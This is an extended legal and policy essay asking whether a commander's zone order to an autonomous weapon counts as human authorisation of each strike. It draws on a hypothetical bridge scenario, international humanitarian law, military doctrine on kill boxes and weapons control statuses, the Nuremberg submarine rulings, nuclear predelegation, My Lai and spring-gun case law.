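# Handing lethal authority to machines in stages: does an order limited to a zone still count as human authorisation?

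## What passes to the machine at each stage

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the Phalanx as the best-known example, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship. The US Navy has used it since 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. Guns like the Phalanx mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning now let armed forces use autonomous weapons against more kinds of target in more kinds of place.

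A commander can approve one strike on one target, or issue a zone order, which is an order to attack whatever fits a description within a set area and time, without naming the individual targets. A person makes a decision in both cases. The dispute is over whether a zone order counts as human authorisation of each death that follows from it, and how much more of the choice can pass to the machine before the order no longer counts.

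States have argued about lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts. The experts accept that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the weapons in full. But UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds no international agreement on which uses to prohibit. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

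### One order, carried out five ways

Suppose a brigade commander has to stop enemy armoured vehicles from crossing a bridge. The stages below all serve this purpose, but they differ in how much of the choosing a person does.

**Stage 1, aimed fire.** A gunner on the near bank sees a tank on the approach road, aims at it and fires. The gunner picks the object, the place and the moment.

**Stage 2, guided approach.** A drone operator marks one tank on a video feed, and software steers the drone through the last stretch (last-mile guidance). The machine must now stay on the right vehicle. If two tanks pass each other in smoke and the software follows the wrong one, it has failed to carry out the operator's choice rather than made a new one. Sari treats homing missiles the same way, since the seeker refines the point of impact on a target that a person has already selected.

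**Stage 3, chosen formation.** A reconnaissance drone finds nine armoured vehicles in column, three kilometres short of the bridge. The commander orders an attack on that column with four munitions, and the munitions' software chooses which four vehicles to hit. ("Chooses", when used of a weapon here, means that its software compares sensor readings with a stored description and ranks the matches.) That choice can decide which crews live or die, but it matters much less to whether the targets are lawful, because a person looked at all nine vehicles and judged them to be the enemy's, and no others could be added to the set after launch.

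**Stage 4, zone order.** There is no column yet when the commander authorises up to six strikes on tracked armoured vehicles inside a two-by-one-kilometre rectangle around the bridge, from 06:00 to 12:00. Munitions circle overhead and strike vehicles that match. The set of possible targets is no longer fixed, because a vehicle that was forty kilometres away when the commander gave the order can drive into the rectangle.

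Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of the same work, describes two Israeli weapons already in the field that can work this way. Crews can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any target is. It orbits, compares the radar signals it picks up with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. The SPICE-250 is closer to the bridge case. Its software learns the features of a target type before the strike and compares them with what its camera picks up in flight, using visible features as a proxy for what matters in law.

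Sari compares this with NATO's procedure for choosing targets, in which people narrow down a pool of candidates over many steps. They collect intelligence on an object, check that intelligence, confirm that the object is a lawful target, approve it, and identify it again just before firing. At stage 4, people still do the early steps, but for the class as a whole. For the individual vehicle, a positive match replaces both the confirmation and the approval. Most of the argument about zone orders is over whether a match can serve as either.

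**At stage 5, the system sets its own bounds.** The enemy stops using the bridge and starts fording the river upstream. The system detects the change in traffic and moves its search area north, keeps operating past noon, or adds fuel lorries to its target class. No person has decided to use force at the ford or against lorries.

Sari doubts that a deployed weapon could take over all of target selection at present, since even headquarters, with far more data and computing power, have automated only separate tasks within it. The case people cite most often against him is Libya in 2020, where a UN panel reported that Kargu-2 drones had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari answers that the panel's account, even at face value, does not establish that the drones developed, checked and validated targets on board. That seems right, but stage 5 does not require a machine that does everything;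 shifting one edge of a rectangle is enough. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a December 2025 draft that later versions replaced, was evidently written with such smaller steps in mind. Under it, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, so someone would have to decide whether a shift of five hundred metres is significant.

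An operation can also move towards stage 5 without any weapon rewriting its orders. If planning software at headquarters proposes the target class, the rectangle and the hours, and an officer accepts them in a few seconds, the result is formally a zone order. Sari notes that such tools can reduce an operator's part to confirmation, and an officer who only confirms has set the bounds only in a weak sense.

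The stage depends on both the order and the weapon. Sari gives the example of a missile that locks on to its target after launch. If the crew fires it at one specific radar, it is a stage 2 weapon. If the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may lock on to any radar of a given type within a search area, the same missile is carrying out something close to a zone order.

### What the person knows

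*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) traces the core problem to the weapon being triggered by its surroundings. The person who launches it therefore neither chooses nor can foresee the "specific target, timing and/or location" of each strike. The "and/or" matters because that person does not lose all of this knowledge at once.

| Stage | Which vehicle? | Where? | When? | How many strikes? |
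|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aimed fire | The one in the sights | At the point of aim | Now | One |
| 2. Guided approach | The one the operator marked | Close to where the operator last saw it | Within the flight time | One |
| 3. Chosen formation | Some of these nine | Wherever the column has got to | Soon after launch | Up to four |
| 4. Zone order | Any that fits, perhaps none | Somewhere in the rectangle | Some time before noon | Anything from none to six |
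| 5. Self-set bounds | Perhaps not even the type | Perhaps outside the rectangle | Perhaps after noon | No firm ceiling, unless the system cannot alter it |

At stage 3, the main decision the person gives up is which vehicle to attack. At stage 4, the person no longer decides exactly which target to attack, where or when, and instead sets a range for each; these ranges are the bounds. The December 2025 draft lists the same four things for states to limit: types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. At stage 5, the ranges are no longer reliable.

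The stages classify orders by who decides what, which is separate from how much the person knows. A commander who gives a zone order for a single strike on the deck of the bridge within ten minutes knows more than one who orders an attack on "that brigade" when the brigade is spread over thirty kilometres of road. Anyone who thinks foresight makes an authorisation good should therefore care more about how tight the bounds are than about the stage, while anyone who thinks a person must have picked out the victim will care about the stage and consider the size of the zone irrelevant.

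### Where "autonomous weapon" begins

Stage 4 falls under every commonly used definition of an autonomous weapon. The definitions from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the GGE's chair are all based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, and differ mainly in the verbs they add. Aimed fire and guided approaches fall outside these definitions.

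Stage 3 is hard to classify. A weapon that picks four vehicles out of nine is selecting targets in the ordinary sense of the word, but US policy classes a weapon as only "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage just the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The GGE chair's draft of June 2026 likewise leaves out cases where people determine "the specific target or group of targets". A bill before the US Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Read literally, the "or" would bring in many stage 2 missiles. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists definitions among the issues that still divide states after more than a decade of talks.

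### Why "the loop" does not sort the cases

Human control over a weapon is usually described by whether a person is in, on or out of "the loop". A person in the loop must approve each strike before the weapon carries it out. A person on the loop watches the weapon, which strikes unless that person stops it. When people are out of the loop, they can neither approve nor stop a strike.

The terms "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe what a person can do after launch, whereas these stages differ in what a person settled beforehand. An operator with a stop button is on the loop at stages 3, 4 and 5, and losing the radio link puts the operator out of the loop at all three. But at stage 3 a person has looked at the nine vehicles, at stage 4 a person has described a kind of vehicle, and at stage 5 the machine has altered that description.

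Boulanin and colleagues have a better scheme, which distinguishes controls on the weapon's parameters of use (type of target, area, time), controls on the environment, and controls through human-machine interaction. The loop terms cover only the last. If the commander closes the bridge road to civilian traffic for the morning, civilians are in much less danger, but the operator's place relative to the loop stays the same.

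Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee much human judgement either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the GGE on an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. The delegation argued that such an operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force", while automation can carry out human judgement. The point about the operator is hard to dispute. The point about automation holds only where someone exercised judgement at some stage, so it supports a carefully drawn zone order but not a system that sets its own zone. It also counts against commanders who set bounds by reflex.

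### The rules that any strike has to meet

Three rules of IHL govern a strike at every stage.

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at military objectives, meaning enemy fighters and objects that serve the enemy's military action, and never at civilians or their property. The US Department of Defense instructs its forces to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. An enemy tank on the approach road is a lawful target, but a tracked crane belonging to a civilian repair firm is not, even if it looks like a tank on a thermal camera.

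Proportionality requires an attacker to hold back, even against a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It may permit an attack on a tank alone on the road but forbid one on the same tank beside a full bus. The test depends on what the attacker could expect at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

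Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies the rules on precautions in attack, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that spare civilians where they can, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

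At stages 1 and 2, one person can apply all of this to one vehicle at one moment. At stage 4, the commander can decide before dawn that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but cannot know whether a bus will be next to one at 09:40.

### Four words that people run together

When a person with the power to do so authorises a use of force, they permit it and make it their own act. Delegation is giving someone or something else part of a choice that one was entitled to make. Attribution is the legal rule by which an act counts as the act of a state. Personal responsibility is an individual's liability to blame or punishment, and usually depends on what they knew, intended or neglected.

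In the earlier example, the commander's zone order runs until noon, and the commander has let a lieutenant decide when to launch each munition. A clerk has mistakenly entered 14:00 as the end time in the control software. At 12:40 the lieutenant, trusting the screen, launches a munition, which destroys the repair firm's crane and kills its driver.

The commander had delegated the timing to the lieutenant and the choice of vehicle to the weapon, but both delegations ended at noon. Nobody with the power to do so had decided that force could be used at 12:40, so nobody authorised the strike. The state is still responsible for the death, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, including clerks' errors. The lieutenant made an honest mistake and the clerk a careless one, and it is quite possible that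 no court would convict either.

If the launch took place at 11:40 and nothing else changed, the state would still answer for the strike, and the lieutenant would still be acting in good faith. But the strike would fall within the order's hours and zone, and the crane, though not an armoured vehicle, would match the stored description of one. This leaves open whether the commander authorised the death.

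The negotiating texts do not settle whether an order limited to a zone counts as human authorisation. Under the December 2025 draft, states and individuals remain responsible at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rule concerns who is accountable after a strike. An employer may have to pay for a driver's crash without having decided that it should happen, and a commander may likewise be accountable for a strike without having authorised it. Accountability alone therefore does not establish that the commander authorised the strike.

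### Three answers

One view is that a commander who sets the bounds authorises every strike within them. Türkiye's delegate came close to this view in the Geneva talks, referring to functions within mission parameters "previously authorized by a human being" (UN transcript). The opposite view, that authority to kill cannot pass to a machine at all, builds on the concern in Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) about removing meaningful human control from decisions to use force. Others hold that a zone order authorises the strikes under it only within strict limits, such as those the ICRC (2026) proposes. These would rule out autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature.

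In the bridge case, the gunner's shot and the guided drone are acceptable under all three views. The system that moves its own rectangle is hard to accept under any of them, since even the most permissive view depends on bounds that a person set. The views differ on the zone order and, to a lesser degree, on the four vehicles out of nine.

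## Zone orders given to soldiers, ships and aircraft

Commanders gave zone orders to people long before any weapon could carry one out by itself. If a platoon of anti-tank gunners replaced the circling munitions at the bridge, the order for up to six strikes between 06:00 and noon could keep its wording. Hardly anyone would deny that the commander authorised the gunners' strikes, even without naming a vehicle. Anyone who accepts the order as authorisation when it goes to the platoon, but not when it goes to the munitions, therefore has to show what the gunners added.

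### Passing authority down a human chain

Cherry and Johnson (2020), two American officers who teach law at the US Naval War College, argue in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that these weapons are under command, much as troops are. They start from "commander's intent", a short statement of an operation's purpose that lets subordinates carry on when the plan no longer fits events. A Marine commander gives her platoon the mission and its goals, and the Marines decide how to achieve them within limits set in advance. In their view, an autonomous system has similar latitude within similar limits.

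The limits on the Marines and on the machine differ in kind, though. The Marines must obey the law of armed conflict, their standing orders and their rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. The limits on the machine, a self-driving car in this example, include geographic restrictions and triggers that return control to a person. Software can stop a car at a boundary without identifying what lies beyond it, but a Marine has to judge whether the man in the doorway is a fighter, and nobody can do that for her before she sees him.

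Delegation is most formal in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to fire. Under *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint manual on countering air and missile threats, one area air defence commander holds the authority to engage. That commander normally passes some or all of it to regional and sector commanders, and must specify the conditions and limits. When a radar aircraft temporarily takes over a sector from a ground control centre, the aircraft and the units under it all acknowledge the transfer. They do so again when the centre takes the sector back, so a missile battery should always know on whose authority it is firing.

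The manual delegates authority over missile defence to the lowest practical level because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. The one exception is for crews defending the United States itself with long-range interceptors, who need positive direction from someone to whom the President has delegated release authority.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Within this chain, commanders set a weapons control status for a particular area and time. US forces use three.

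| Status | What a crew may fire at | An aircraft the crew cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on an order from proper higher authority | Hold fire |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Targets identified as hostile under the current rules of engagement | Hold fire |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly under the current rules of engagement | May fire |

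Weapons tight and weapons free come close to being zone orders. Each specifies a volume of airspace, a period and a description, and leaves the crew to find targets that fit. A commander can apply different statuses to different weapons or areas, for example by declaring a weapons-free zone around a government site and keeping the airspace beyond it weapons tight. Self-defence is still allowed under all three statuses, and U.S. Air Force doctrine treats it as inherent in every weapon control procedure, though it may not extend to defending others. *JP 3-01* normally allows a unit to shoot at any missile that directly threatens it, even a friendly one.

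Under weapons tight, a crew needs evidence that an aircraft is hostile before firing, whereas under weapons free it may fire at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. Weapons free is therefore hard to reconcile with the US Department of Defense's presumption of protection. A crew may well be unable to identify an airliner with a dead transponder as friendly, even though it is not hostile.

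A crew that applied only the weapons-free test could kill a planeload of civilians while complying with its weapons control status, because the test mainly protects friendly aircraft. Someone has to do more to make the resulting shots lawful. Planners can close the airspace to civil traffic, or the crew can apply the rules of engagement and the law to what it sees on the screen. Only the planners can finish their part before the order goes out.

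A commander who can reach the crew can also take back some of the choice given to them, so the original order does not have to get everything right. An order to "cease engagement" stops crews from firing at a designated target, but missiles already in flight may continue. The emergency order, "hold fire", also requires crews to stop those missiles if the equipment allows.

### What free-fire areas and kill boxes waive

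On land, one of the nearest equivalents is the free-fire area, a designated area into which any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. Under US fire-support doctrine, only the commander with authority over the ground may create one, usually at division level or above. It speeds up fire and gives aircraft somewhere to drop munitions they need to get rid of before landing.

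A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which pilots may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who established it. They also don't need terminal attack control, the procedure in which a controller clears an aircraft to release its weapons. Waiving this procedure is serious because it removes a person who might have noticed a mistake.

Almost all other restrictions stay in force. For both measures, the doctrine still requires fires to comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war, and states that designating the area does not authorise anyone to fire into it indiscriminately. A pilot in a kill box must still identify the target, decide whether it is a military objective and weigh the expected harm to civilians.

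The inventors of the kill box seem to have been thinking more about air traffic than about the choice of victims. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) traces it to the 1991 Gulf War, when planners divided the map into boxes about thirty nautical miles long to keep aircraft out of each other's way. Each box was more than a thousand times the size of the rectangle at the bridge. Pilots known as killer scouts supplied information on targets inside the boxes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners split each box into nine squares. Every part of the map now lay in a kill box, so controllers soon began using the boxes as ordinary map references, even to send aircraft to refuel.

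In 2005 the services clarified how kill boxes would be used. Controllers would send aircraft to one only to attack. Blue boxes allowed fire only from aircraft, while purple boxes also allowed artillery, usually by keeping the aircraft above a set altitude. Neuenswander and colleagues report that some officers thought the name "kill box" too barbaric, but the services kept it.

A kill box alone is not a zone order, because it has an area and a time but no target class. It becomes part of one when a pilot also receives a mission, such as destroying armour in that box before noon. Kill boxes are therefore not proof that armed forces already authorise killing by area, since setting one up waives coordination without deciding whom to kill. The waiver is safe only if someone else makes that decision, which the doctrine assigns to the people who fire.

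### Vietnam's free-fire zones

In the Vietnam War, a South Vietnamese official, often the province chief, would approve a free-fire zone in advance, and American units could then shell or bomb inside it without asking for clearance each time. The US command later preferred the term "specified strike zone". Planners assumed the civilians had gone, because leaflets and loudspeakers had warned them to leave or troops had moved them out.

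Many residents stayed, or came back to their fields. Some soldiers and pilots then assumed that anyone they saw inside the boundary was an enemy fighter, although the zone had formally waived only the need for clearance to fire, not the need to identify targets.

No international court ruled on the zones. Their defenders could argue that firing into an area endangers no civilians if none are there, which makes the defence depend on whether the area was in fact empty, and a warning cannot establish that. Under Additional Protocol I, which the United States has never ratified, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and staying at home after a leaflet drop is not taking part. A person on the spot could check whether anyone had stayed, but an official drawing the boundary months earlier could not.

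### Zones at sea

Navies have the longest record of declaring zones, and a court has judged one set of these zones. Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone in February 1915 and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,100 people.

In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, treats the submarine campaign as a precedent for autonomous weapons. Bell argues that a new weapon was used without meaningful human control and that its limitations made precise identification nearly impossible. The *Lusitania* is a poor example of this. According to his war diary, the submarine's commander had identified her as a large passenger steamer before he chose to fire. The failure lay in what his superiors had told him he could sink, and having a person at the periscope did not correct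 it.

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War, gave both orders defined by type of target and orders defined by area. In October 1939 he told his captains to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning, on the ground that they could expect resistance. In January 1940 U-boats received an order to "make immediately unrestricted use of weapons against all ships" in a defined part of the North Sea.

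The international tribunal at Nuremberg judged both against the London Protocol of 1936, under which a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before getting the people aboard to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. It declined to convict Dönitz for attacks on British armed merchant ships, because they had become part of the naval war. The Admiralty had armed them, put many in convoys, told them to report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram submarines where they could. But the Tribunal held that sinking neutral ships without warning because they had entered a zone broke the Protocol. The states that signed it knew about the zones of the First World War and had made no exception for them.

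The order that survived named a class of target and no area, while the one that failed was based on an area and covered neutral ships that had done nothing except enter it. This suggests that the legality of a zone order has to rest on its description of the target. A tighter boundary cannot make up for a description that includes ships that should not be attacked.

The Tribunal also held submarine captains to a strict duty towards each ship they encountered. Dönitz's lawyers argued that rescuing crews would endanger the submarine. The judges answered that a captain who could not rescue a crew should let the merchant ship "pass harmless before his periscope". Only the captain could perform that duty, at the moment of the encounter, and his admiral could not waive it by declaring a zone.

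It is unclear how much the ruling restrained anyone. The judges did not base Dönitz's ten-year prison sentence on his breaches of submarine law, because the British Admiralty had ordered the sinking of all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and the US Navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from the day the United States entered the war.

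Another of the January 1940 orders let U-boats sink most ships without warning in waters near the enemy's coast "in which the use of mines can be pretended". The German command wanted to authorise these sinkings without admitting responsibility, by blaming them on mines.

The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by lawyers and naval experts, follows the Nuremberg judgment. A belligerent cannot escape its duties under international humanitarian law by establishing a zone. The same law applies inside and outside the zone, whose extent and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The belligerent must also announce the zone and give neutral ships safe passage where they need it. The manual is not a treaty, but navies take it seriously.

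In May 1982, during the Falklands War, HMS *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside Britain's declared exclusion zone, killing 323 people. An enemy warship is a military objective inside or outside such a zone, although many people thought the cruiser's position made the sinking unlawful. The submarine had lacked permission to attack under Britain's rules of engagement until ministers changed them that day.

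### When the area becomes the target

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives as a single one when they are in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. If three enemy tanks stand in different streets of the town beyond the bridge, a commander may order an attack on each, subject to proportionality, but may not shell the whole town as if it were a single target.

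The article does not prohibit zone orders as such. The gunners at the bridge attack vehicles, and the rectangle is only where they look for them. This distinction between target and search area holds as long as a person or machine in the zone reliably tells one object from another. If the gunners start firing at every engine they hear, they are bombarding the rectangle rather than attacking the tracked armoured vehicles named in the order. The article forbids such bombardment where civilians are concentrated.

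Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an adversary with this, or conducting hostilities on this basis. Article 41 protects people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. An attacker must spare anyone he recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*.

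If a tank inside the rectangle stops at 09:40 and its crew climb out with their hands up, the tank still fits the order, which has more than two hours to run. A gunner who sees the crew does not need to ask the commander to amend the order, because Article 41 already binds the gunner too. He can spare the men and deal with the empty tank later.

The words "should recognise" are hard to apply when no gunner is there. On one reading, the duty never arises because nobody was in a position to recognise anything, but that would let an attacker escape the duty by choosing equipment that cannot detect surrender. On another, a commander who sends such a weapon where surrenders are likely is conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. But gunners firing over a hill cannot see raised hands either, and lawyers do not ordinarily regard all unobserved artillery fire as a denial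 of quarter. The better view is probably that the duty falls on whoever plans the attack and grows stricter as surrender becomes more likely, though the text of the two articles does not spell this out.

### Eisenhower's advance authority

President Eisenhower's advance authorisation to use nuclear weapons was a carefully drafted conditional order. In May 1957 he approved guidelines that let certain commanders use them if an attack came and nobody could reach him. Officials then spent more than two years writing the instructions. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, describes Eisenhower tightening the wording draft by draft.

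**Who could act.** In their memorandum to the head of Strategic Air Command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) called the recipients "Authorizing Commanders", who led the top American commands, such as those for Europe and the Atlantic. According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, the original authorisation could extend down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no further. Eisenhower was uneasy about delegating even that far. He told officials in 1958 that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". Later that year, according to the National Security Archive, he did not want the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to have the authority without his specific approval.

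The authority applied only when urgency clearly ruled out a specific decision by the President or someone empowered to act for him, and it lapsed as soon as either could be reached. An attack on American forces abroad had to show, in the words the National Security Archive quotes, an "evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective", so a border skirmish was not enough. An early draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), would also have limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the President.

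By 1964 the instructions, which Eisenhower's successors kept essentially unchanged, covered four emergencies. President Johnson's national security adviser set them out in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | Duty to contact the President first | Permitted target |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
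| Imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to prevent the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US, calling for retaliation | Make every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Make every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

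Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would explode in the upper atmosphere or over the open sea. Eisenhower thought that deciding to use them there, where only military forces would suffer, was "a very much less serious matter". He judged how much choice a president could safely delegate by how likely civilians were to be present. Many people now defend automatic guns on warships on the same grounds.

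President Eisenhower authorised a class of responses to a class of attacks, but a commander acting on his authority would still have had to judge that the conditions held before authorising the particular strike. Eisenhower considered that judgement important enough to want the Deputy Secretary of Defense to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" on the "letter and spirit" of the text. He would not have needed the meeting if he had thought the conditions could be applied without judgement.

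In a surviving passage, the JCS memorandum to the Atlantic commander told him to try every available means of communication to find out whether an attack on the United States had happened. He could assume one had only after establishing that communication was impossible. The loss of communication thus took the place of evidence of a nuclear attack, much as a sensor match at the bridge takes the place of a finding that a vehicle belongs to the enemy.

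Lost communications are weak evidence of an attack. In November 1961 Strategic Air Command lost contact at the same moment with its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and with the air-defence headquarters in Colorado. Crews prepared for take-off. Officers then reached a bomber on patrol near Thule, whose crew reported that the base was intact. The cause turned out to be an overheated motor at a telephone relay station. A commander can look for further evidence of this kind. A circuit that released weapons whenever the lines went dead would have had a written condition much like the Atlantic commander's, but no person to question whether the silence meant an attack.

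The case also shows the risk of relying on human discretion. Burr points out that the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so the European commander could have started a nuclear war in response to a successful tank offensive. Eisenhower relied heavily on his confidence in a few men he knew.

### The duty to refuse

A human subordinate can also refuse. On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, which the captain denied. The judge at Calley's court-martial told the panel that a soldier must obey as a reasoning person, not as a machine. In 1971 the panel convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people.

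In *United States v. Calley* (1973), the Court of Military Appeals upheld Calley's conviction. An order excuses a subordinate unless he knew it was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was in the circumstances. The dissenting judge thought this test was too hard on soldiers of limited ability and wanted to ask what a person of the most basic understanding would have known. But the majority thought no soldier, however ignorant, could have believed he was allowed to kill unresisting infants and other captives.

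Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is similar. Someone who commits a crime under orders can escape responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The article limits a defence but does not create a duty to disobey. The ICRC's study of customary law goes further and finds that every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

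This duty is a limited safeguard. A few soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers to protect them. Most of the others did nothing to stop the killing, and some carried it out. Advocates of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that a weapon that fired only at tracked armoured vehicles would not have fired on those villagers. The duty also applies only to flagrantly unlawful orders. The order at the bridge is not flagrantly unlawful, so a gunner would have no grounds to refuse it.

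The gunners mostly interpret the commander's order rather than refuse it. One who recognises the repair firm's crane holds his fire because he understands that the commander did not mean him to shoot at it. The warnings attached to kill boxes, the reference to the rules of engagement in "weapons free" and the rescue duty that Dönitz's captains ignored all depend on somebody making such judgements after the order goes out.

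The person who checks a target need not be the person who fires. An artillery crew shooting at coordinates twenty kilometres away does not know what is there, and the law accepts this as long as an observer or a planner has checked the target. The law therefore tolerates zone orders only if people bound by it, somewhere between the general order and the particular strike, can make the checks that the commander could not make in advance.

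At stage 4 there may be no such people. The commander can still rely on the long practice of giving zone orders, but only for judgements that someone can make soundly before the munitions are launched. A commander with gunners at the bridge can leave them to decide what to do if a crane turns up, or a crew with their hands raised, but a commander using munitions has to provide for both before 06:00, by choosing a better sensor, closing the road or keeping someone on watch with the means to stop the attack.

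## Mines, sentry guns and automatic defences

A landowner who sets a trap, like the commander with munitions at the bridge, has to make all his judgements before he leaves. Courts and governments have dealt with such devices for two centuries. Most used only a wire or a pressure plate, without software, and struck people their owners never saw.

### Spring guns

A spring gun is a loaded firearm that fires when someone moves a wire tied to its trigger. English landowners set them against poachers and thieves. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man was gathering nuts in a wood where he knew there were spring guns, and stepped on a wire. The judges found for the landowner. One of them, Holroyd, reasoned that a trespasser who had notice of the guns fired the shot himself, so it was not the landowner's act.

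In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a man shot by a spring gun won his case against the garden owner who had set it. The owner had lost flowers and roots worth more than £20, so he rigged the gun to wires across his walled tulip garden and gave no warning. The victim had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. Judge Burrough noted that the owner could not even have detained the man had he been there, and held that nobody may do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly.

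In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), the Supreme Court of Connecticut addressed Holroyd's argument. The case was about poisoned chickens, but the court considered that the same principle governed spring guns. Justice Sherman imagined the owner of a hundred-acre field who announces that he will be there with a loaded gun at a given time, then shoots a trespasser. Nobody would call that the trespasser's act. An owner who sets a spring gun intends the same result and arranges the means, while the trespasser hopes to avoid it. Sherman thought it absurd that the shot should be the owner's act if he stood and watched, but the victim's if he went home first. The court attributed the shot to whoever had set the gun.

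Sherman's reasoning supports the view that strikes under a zone order are the commander's own. But he relied on the owner's intention to shoot whoever trod on the wire, and the commander at the bridge has no such intention towards a crane driver. Sherman also attributed the shot to the owner to hold him liable for it. Authorisation must also make the force permitted, and the landowner had no power to permit it.

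In the best-known modern case, Edward and Bertha Briney set up a shotgun in an empty farmhouse in Iowa after ten years of break-ins there. They tied it to an iron bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed much of his lower leg.

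In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a jury's award of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages to a man shot by a spring gun while trying to take jars from the Brineys' unoccupied farmhouse. Under the ruling, an owner may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do in person, and he could not lawfully have shot a man for taking jars. The dissenting judge wanted a jury to decide whether the Brineys had meant to hit anyone, since they claimed they only wanted to frighten intruders.

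Under this rule, whether the shot is lawful depends on who opens the door, but the gun cannot distinguish one person from another. The same gun might lawfully stop a murderous intruder or unlawfully maim a thief. In one of the earlier cases the Iowa court listed, a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked front door of a shoe-repair shop.

At the bridge, the spring-gun rule would allow far more than it allowed the Brineys, because a soldier may fire at enemy tanks on sight. But it is stricter than IHL in one respect. It would prohibit a munition from attacking the repair firm's crane, because a gunner on the spot who recognised the crane could not lawfully have fired at it. Article 57 requires only what was feasible for the people who planned or decided on the attack, who may have been many kilometres away.

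Courts could judge these cases only after a gun had hurt someone. In *State v. Moore* (1863), Connecticut's judges held that setting a spring gun was not unlawful in itself, although the owner might be held responsible for any injuries. Section 31 of Britain's *Offences against the Person Act 1861* makes it an offence to set a spring gun or similar device intending it to kill or seriously injure a trespasser, even if nobody comes near it. It is also an offence to take over a property and knowingly leave such a device in place. The only exception for weapons used against people is a device protecting a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise.

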